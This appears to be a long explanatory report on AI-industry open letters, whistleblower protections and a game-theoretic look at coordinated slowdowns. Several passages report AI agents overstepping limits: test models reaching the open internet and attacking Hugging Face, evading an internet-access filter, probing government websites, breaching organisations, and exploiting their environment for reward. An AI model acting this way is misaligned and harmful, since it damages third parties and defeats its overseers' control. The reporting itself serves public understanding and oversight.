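Savitt also implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). As a lawyer for the other side, Savitt had every reason to suggest this, and the dates alone can't establish Musk's motive. The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand* reports that Musk told the court xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had a "very small market share" and was only "technically" a competitor of OpenAI. Its small share in 2026 is weak evidence of what he hoped for in March 2023.

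Some of his conduct does fit the letter. In June 2023 he repeated his call for strong regulation. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. This counts in his favour because the letter was a petition, and he backed the kind of rule he had asked for even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

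### Emad Mostaque and the laboratory employees

Mostaque signed as chief executive of Stability AI, the company that helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. In April 2023, about three weeks after the letter became public, Stability AI released a set of small language models called StableLM. They were much less capable than GPT-4, so the release was compatible with the letter's request. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, long after the six-month pause would have ended, and said he would work on decentralised AI. Unlike Musk, he already ran a well-known AI company when he signed, and readers could see this interest beside his name on the list.

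The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories included three DeepMind researchers, whose laboratory could plausibly train a model more powerful than GPT-4. One of them, Krakovna, had also co-founded the Institute. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023) adds that engineers from Meta and Google signed. In May 2023, during the six months of the proposed pause, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model, which was roughly what the signatories it employed had asked it to stop doing.

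A researcher cannot pause a company alone, and the letter contains no promise to resign or refuse work. The signatories also wanted laboratories to focus on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. A signatory who spent the six months on this work followed that recommendation, even if their employer kept training larger models. A signatory who helped train Gemini would be in a more awkward position, but hardly a hypocrite if they would have welcomed a pause that covered everyone. Readers cannot tell from the signatures which signatories did either kind of work, or what they argued for inside their companies.

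### Academics and campaigners

Bengio changed his work more than most prominent signatories did. Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he was then scientific director, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). He has since moved his research towards AI safety, chaired the International AI Safety Report, and in 2025 launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer AI systems. He could have complied with the letter without doing any of this, because he was not training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

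The Institute consulted him while drafting the letter, so he was already worried before he signed. That worry probably led him both to sign and to change his research, so the change isn't good evidence that signing influenced him.

Russell, who had worked on the control of advanced AI for years, continued that work. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* lists him and Bengio among researchers interviewed much later about why they were still worried. Most academic signatories had nothing comparable to change.

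The campaigners also kept campaigning, as one would expect. By September 2023 the Institute was urging governments to make developers register large amounts of computing power and obtain licences before deploying powerful systems. It organised the superintelligence statement in 2025, and in September 2026 it was still pressing world leaders for practical measures. But campaigning was already the campaigners' job, and they sacrificed much less by continuing than a company would have by pausing. Their consistency therefore gives little indication of what they would have done if they had run a laboratory.

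### Does a collective pause excuse carrying on alone?

Signatories who kept training models can be accused of hypocrisy, since they had said training should stop. The usual answer is that they asked for everyone to stop together. If one laboratory pauses alone, its competitors continue, the dangerous models still appear, and the one that paused has less influence over them. The Institute argued similarly in its FAQs, suggesting that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist in Struckman and Kupiec's study, thought a pause was unlikely partly because companies did not trust each other to keep to one.

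I think this argument is a good defence for anyone already in the race. It would apply best to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who did not sign. Among the signatories, it applies mainly to employees of those laboratories. Academics and campaigners don't need it, and on the evidence of StableLM neither does Mostaque, because none of them is known to have been training a model that the request covered.

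The argument is much weaker for someone who starts a new competitor. An established company that stops alone gives up its position and achieves little, but Musk had no comparable position to give up in early March 2023. Founding xAI also made a collective pause slightly harder to arrange, because it added another company that would eventually have to agree, and that would be buying processors and hiring engineers in what the signatories called an "out-of-control race".

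Musk's defenders could reply that one more company made little difference, and that if the leading laboratories were careless, the world needed a more careful one. Many people in AI safety have reasoned this way. But this separate defence depends on the new company being more careful, which is hard to argue given Grok's record. Axios noted during the trial that the chatbot had posted racist messages and generated sexual images of adults without their consent, as well as explicit images of children.

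Musk also stood to gain from the pause. A limit set at GPT-4 would have held back the leaders while others caught up, whatever a signatory's reasons for supporting it. The advantage would probably have been small, since Grok was still behind GPT-4 after seven months, as the Institute's point about catching up implied. Still, readers who saw Musk's name near the top of the list would have wanted to know that he had just founded an AI company. This is the best-supported criticism of his signature, because it rests on two dates and a job description, not on a guess about his motives.

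### Did the letter slow anything down?

There is no good evidence that the letter affected training. In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he presented this as a correction to an early draft of the letter rather than a response to its request. OpenAI may therefore have had its own reasons for doing part of what the signatories wanted. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

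In their FAQs of 31 March 2023, the letter's organisers said their "central hope" was that the companies racing to develop AI would pause and coordinate. Six months later one of the organisers, Tegmark, told the Guardian, in an interview reposted on the Nexa mailing list, that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. The two accounts are compatible, since the organisers could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but the later account makes the letter look more successful.

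The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The institute pointed to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said in the same announcement that there had been "a lot of talk" but no new laws, and that no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

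Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* similarly concluded that AI development was "still charging ahead", but that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, told Axios that the coming British summit on AI safety was the best chance of "slowing down" development. Axios called this a subtle reframing of his original goal.

A year later, Aguirre (2024) acknowledged in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. He saw progress in an executive order by President Biden, the declaration 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act.

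It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT had alarmed many people before anyone signed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so that gain was short-lived. There is better evidence that the letter directly influenced UNESCO, which cited it within days when urging governments to implement UNESCO's principles on AI ethics. The letter very probably increased public attention to AI risk, as most participants in Struckman and Kupiec's study had hoped, but nobody has measured by how much.

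Some people thought the letter did harm. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, "advocating for an unhelpful pause" was among the more common answers to a question about the AI safety movement's mistakes. But the interviewees did not agree on what the mistakes were, and they may not have been a representative sample.

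"Pacing the Frontier", a later effort by employees, referred to pacing development instead of a pause or a shutdown. It asked governments to lay the groundwork for intervention but did not call for immediate intervention. thezvi praised both choices in July 2026.

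## What became of the demands in the 2024 right-to-warn letter?

OpenAI gave up the exit agreements that angered the signatories of the right-to-warn letter, but no frontier lab is known to have accepted all four of their demands. Laws in California and the European Union now protect some AI staff who report dangers to the authorities. The European rules also protect people who go public, under certain conditions. A channel for warnings may not be enough. In 2026, two OpenAI employees took their worries about weak monitoring to top executives, and they say nothing changed before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

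### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. They say OpenAI backed down because of the press coverage.

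Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though the signature doesn't show that he had read every clause. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. Whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the policy, which The Information reports OpenAI has since removed.

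The letter appeared on 4 June. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind. Five signatories still worked at one of the two companies, and only one of those five, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, signed by name. Kokotajlo said the current OpenAI employees feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024).

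*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. TIME reported that OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", which did not commit it to any of the four demands.

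### No non-disparagement agreements over risk

The first demand was that companies not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay. OpenAI has met most of this demand. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them. It promised in the October 2024 version of its safety policy that no such term would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

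The companies made these promises about their own conduct and can revise them. The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, and it graded no company above a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). That finding concerns safety commitments in general, so it does not show that any company has restored the old exit terms.

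Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have made a similar promise. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting a critical memoir, based on a non-disparagement agreement in her severance terms. Her book was mostly not about AI, but the case shows that a company can still enforce such terms years after an employee leaves.

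Nobody outside the companies is known to have audited their exit agreements. OpenAI's became public only because former employees took some risk to talk about them, so the lack of similar reports about a competitor is weak evidence that its agreements are better.

### A verifiably anonymous reporting channel

The second demand was for a "verifiably" anonymous channel through which current and former staff could reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Employees should be able to check that the company cannot identify them, rather than trust a promise that nobody will try.

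OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI linked to it, while xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private. Meta was not in the survey. By the end of 2025, Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, has pressed the companies hardest to publish their whistleblowing policies. When it began a campaign for this in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its policy, and had done so only after its exit agreements became a scandal, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025). The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

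The group's scorecard also covers what happens after someone files a report. According to the version in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Companies*, from the 2025 campaign, none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral published outcome data. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many people used the channels, or whether those people were still employed a year later.

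These checks are limited. The Institute relied on the companies' own answers, and according to the post *Call on AI Companies*, the Initiative grades only transparency, not the quality of a policy or a company's past treatment of whistleblowers. An unpublished policy could be better than a published one. Publication mainly helps former staff, who have lost access to internal documents, and outsiders who want to compare companies.

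The signatories promised to use such a channel first if one were available. No company is known to offer one that reaches all three of the recipients they listed, so the condition has probably not been met, and they have neither kept nor broken the promise.

### A culture of open criticism

The third demand, that companies support open criticism by their staff, is the hardest to check. Most of the evidence comes from disputed dismissals.

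A hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing harm from future AI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024, before the right-to-warn letter was published. He said the company cited a leak of other information, but that the real reason was political. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

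In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this, and argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) makes a similar argument about further firings at OpenAI that autumn. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in it.

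Outsiders can't settle any of these cases. A dismissal soon after a complaint is consistent with retaliation, but the person who complained may also have broken a rule. The pattern would be easier to interpret if OpenAI published how many people raise concerns and how many of them leave within a year.

Employees' willingness to sign their names is another clue. Four of the five current employees who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously, compared with about 24% of the launch-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 letter asking for US government help. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so signing it carried much less risk. About a third of the signatories of the April 2026 letter to Google's chief executive were anonymous, which suggests that many staff still consider it dangerous to criticise an employer's decision.

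### No retaliation for going public

The fourth and most ambitious demand was that companies promise not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is known to have accepted it.

The companies have a serious objection to such a promise, because an employee could decide alone that the internal process had failed and that a document concerned risk. If the employee was wrong, the company could not undo the disclosure, and details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The signatories partly anticipated this by agreeing that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also explicitly protected trade secrets in their third demand, though not in the fourth.

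They answered that letting staff complain only to the company would be worse, because a company that ignored a danger would also control who heard about it. An independent organisation with the right expertise could reduce the conflict, because it could judge a document without publishing it. The second demand included such an organisation among the recipients for staff concerns, so a company that accepted that demand in full would have less to fear from the fourth.

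### What passed into law

California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or to use contracts to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and regularly inform their directors, so part of the letter's second demand is now a legal duty.

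The law's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

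The EU went further in one respect. Its AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The directive comes close to the fourth demand by allowing people to go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

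It still falls short of that demand, because the directive covers only breaches of EU law, and something can be dangerous without breaching it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack. An employee in San Francisco might also struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

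The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). A coalition of 22 groups has backed the bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

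The bill would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law, which addresses the signatories' main complaint about existing protections. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. But according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would protect only reports made to Congress, the Justice Department or the employer, so it would not protect someone who went to a newspaper.

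| Law | Position in late 2026 | Whom it protects | Does it protect going to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No |
| EU AI Act with the whistleblower directive | Protection due from August 2026 | Current and former staff and contractors who report a breach | Yes, if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
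| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Current and former staff and contractors | No |

A federal law could also remove some existing state requirements. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft bill that would cancel most of the main AI laws of California, Illinois and New York. He says it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Protections for staff might survive such a bill, but a whistleblower in California could cite fewer legal duties that a company had breached.

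### What the signatories did next

Seven of the 13 signatories gave their names. Kokotajlo has been the most prominent since. He founded the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and continues to criticise OpenAI in public. He seems to have kept his equity because OpenAI backed down, but he couldn't have known that it would when he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. None of the others is known to have given up equity.

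William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September about the risks he had seen there. In April 2025 he, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright were among twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a court brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, who had also advised the right-to-warn signatories for free.

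The others attracted less attention. Hilton does theoretical safety research at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Daniel Ziegler co-wrote a 2025 paper with METR. Ramana Kumar, who had also signed the pause letter, had left DeepMind by June 2024. Nanda stayed at DeepMind and leads a team that studies what happens inside neural networks. He had asked for the freedom to criticise and had not promised to leave, so staying is consistent with what he signed.

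Four of the seven went on to oppose OpenAI publicly or in court. The letter probably did not cause this, since all four had already left the company and were worried enough to organise or sign a protest.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

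The evidence for this is fairly good. The reporters saw the messages, and OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, did not directly dispute the exchange in the reply they published. He said that the company took concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and needed to "move faster" on security. But the sources are anonymous, and in any large company someone has probably warned about whatever later goes wrong. A critic could ask how many similar warnings were mistaken.

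OpenAI's own investigation answers part of this objection. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team had noticed by 26 May that models in testing had reached the open internet. The evaluation continued after another alert in June. The models in the test also lacked systems to review and block risky actions automatically, which is close to the two employees' complaint. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

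Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in one training run the agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their tools failed, and that OpenAI sometimes accidentally rewarded them for it. Closer monitoring might have caught this, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented the attack.

Former staff described similar complaints about ordinary security. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people told Reuters that workers had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board since before late 2022 that outsiders could obtain its secrets too easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security because it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world.

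In both cases the warnings reached people with the power to act. The second demand would not have helped much, because it concerns whether staff can reach the right people safely. The signatories did not ask companies to answer a warning or explain why they rejected it. California's monthly updates partly address this, but a company can send an update without changing anything in response to the warning.

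Outside researchers had similar trouble. The Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme in September 2026. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI and its head of information security. They responded quickly, so knowing the right person seems to have mattered more than using the formal channel.

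OpenAI's management did act on internal warnings in August and September, but only after a public disaster had made them much harder to ignore. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns.

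### Did anyone use the protections?

Nobody is publicly known to have relied on SB 53 or the EU rules over the 2026 incidents. Reports to the authorities are confidential, so some may have been made. California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports each year from 2027, which should give outsiders their first figures.

The two OpenAI employees did roughly what the signatories had proposed in 2024. They raised the problem inside the company and went to the press after that failed. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had also tried to solve problems internally first.

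The employees spoke to reporters anonymously and without permission. SB 53 might have covered their emails to executives if their jobs involved safety incidents and the danger was large enough, but it would not have covered their conversations with reporters. In practice, the newspaper protected them by keeping their identities secret.

Others spoke only after leaving. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Sofia Liguori also resigned publicly from Google DeepMind in October, though over military contracts.

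Wiblin thinks staff should object loudly and sometimes quit in public, because companies worry that their employees will decide the company is on the wrong side. OpenAI's 2024 reversal over exit agreements supports his view, since it came within days of the press coverage and no new law required it. But a contract clause is easy to change. The two employees who wanted better monitoring asked OpenAI to delay a model, and the executives refused.

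## What happens to promises to slow down if others do?

No frontier laboratory is known to have slowed its work because a competitor agreed to do the same. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that comes closest to a conditional pledge, asks the US government to help make a joint slowdown possible, but its signatories promise nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the following weeks, but in response to failures in their own systems. The conditional commitment with the clearest result was the threat by most of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 to leave unless the board resigned. Most of the board was gone within days.

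### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two laboratories must each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for a laboratory, counting both its commercial position and its safety.

| What the laboratory does | What its rival does | Payoff in the assurance game | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 4 | 4 |
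| Races | Slows | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

The games differ in only one number, the payoff from racing while the rival slows. In the assurance game, a laboratory does best by copying its rival. It gets 4 instead of 3 by slowing if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 0 by racing if the rival races. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *p*, its average payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so it should slow if *p* is above two-thirds. A believable promise could be enough to raise *p* above two-thirds for both laboratories, and neither would then want to break it.

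Slowing down together becomes harder with more competitors. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing, and the arrangement fails if any one of them keeps racing. The chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just too low.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each laboratory gains by breaking it, even if it expects the other to keep its word.

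A penalty can change this. If inspectors catch a racing laboratory with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty for racing is *qF*. Once *qF* is above 1, racing against a rival that slows is worth less than the 4 from slowing too, so the laboratories are back in an assurance game. Once it is above 2, slowing is best whatever the rival does. To restore the assurance game, *F* must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 10 if they catch a tenth. Without verification, no penalty is large enough, because *q* is zero.

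Repeating the contest can also deter cheating. Suppose cheating becomes visible after one round and the rival then races in every later round. A cheat gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, instead of 4 every time. Cheating brings no gain on average if the contest has at least a one-in-three chance of continuing after each round. But if one laboratory could gain a decisive lead by automating AI research, there might be no later round in which its rival could punish it.

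It is hard to tell from the companies' statements whether they would slow down if their rivals did. A laboratory that intends to race still gains if its rival slows, so it has a reason to promise that it would slow too. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this incentive can make such promises uninformative even in an assurance game, where each side does best if both cooperate.

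### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for, and who signed it

The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to help build "technical and governance tools" for a common pace. In the letter, which thezvi reproduces and endorses, the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

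| Employer | Signatures on launch day | Approximate share of staff | Senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah, co-founders |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of DeepMind; Anca Dragan, a vice president for AI safety |
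| Meta | 62 | No figure | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research |

The signature counts come from akrolsmir's copy of the list. Andrew Trask calculated the shares by counting names that evening and dividing by the number of employees on LinkedIn, so they are rough. They cover recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, among the prominent names.

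Some had signed earlier letters. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 pause letter, and their colleague Neel Nanda had signed the right-to-warn letter. Elon Musk's xAI was the most conspicuous absence. Its absence matters because a single large company outside a plan to slow down together could give the others a reason to keep racing.

Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI endorsed it less directly, saying it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

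Neither the letter nor these endorsements commit a company to slow down if the others do. A signatory could train and release a larger model the next day and recruit a competitor's engineers without breaking a commitment. The signatories ask a government to provide verification and perhaps penalties, but do not say what they will do once these exist.

### Can a laboratory stop alone?

Several signatories defended the letter by saying it asks for something no company can do by itself. For this reason, Vie McCoy of OpenAI called it the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival therefore requires coordination. Gao's wording is more careful, because a company that is unwilling to stop alone may still be able to.

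Dean Ball, who was working at OpenAI by July 2026, had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement. He signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it calls for the kind of planning he had found missing from the earlier text. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He suggested that an arrangement could begin with the United States and China.

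Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He welcomed its admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought phrases such as "security measures" made the problem sound solvable by ordinary methods, and that readers and signatories would understand "emerging risks" very differently. thezvi agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is.

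Critics can also object that the letter requires nothing of its signatories. They could have promised to support a slowdown at work if their competitors accepted one, or to refuse to help their employer evade it. Neither promise would have required much of them until competitors accepted a slowdown, and either would have given competitors some evidence of how a laboratory's own staff would behave. Defenders would probably reply that fewer people would have signed, and that a government may pay more attention to 1,200 names than to 200.

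The defence that no company can act alone also applies in fewer cases than it seems to. thezvi thinks that laboratories invest far too little in alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), and that moving resources there would be "selfishly good" for each of them. If he is right, a company could do some of the slowing that safety requires whatever its rivals do. But the defence is still strong against asking one company to give up frontier development for a year while the others continue.

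Jacob Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who both signed the letter on launch day, later quit their jobs. Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, and Liguori left Google DeepMind in October over military contracts. The letter doesn't mention resignation, so it didn't commit either of them to leaving.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already restricted one model before the letter existed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new tests and better monitoring.

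| When | Company | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack |
| By 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests; its higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Breaches of three organisations during tests |
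| After 20 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around a filter on its internet access |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the company's August measures, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes Anthropic's. Reports differ somewhat about the September pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's own report, connects it with the agent that evaded the filter, while the Associated Press connects it with earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

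Each of these pauses followed a company's own problems. None depended on a competitor pausing too, and OpenAI did not make resuming its training conditional on what Anthropic or Google did. Neither company that paused is known to have given the letter as a reason.

The letter may still have had some influence, for instance by making it easier for staff to argue for caution. But the timing is poor evidence of this, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the people who signed the letter and ran the companies, and could have led to the letter and the pause independently. McCoy mentioned "recent events" when explaining the decision to sign.

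The pauses weaken the claim that a laboratory can never stop alone. OpenAI gave up weeks of training during a race, and then a planned release. Still, the August pause was short, and the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fixing a model that attacks other companies is also in its maker's interest, since customers, regulators and courts may punish the maker if it happens again. A laboratory could pause to fix such a model in either game without being ready to slow down for a collective agreement.

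### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access comparable to an employee's. Amodei promised first, without waiting for a guarantee that others would follow, and Altman, his main competitor, publicly agreed to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could supply part of the verification that a joint slowdown would need. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators could watch models during training, speak to staff and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. It chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner, and each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since the previous December, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic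 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should do this work.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened, at least with some evaluators.

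A week later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.
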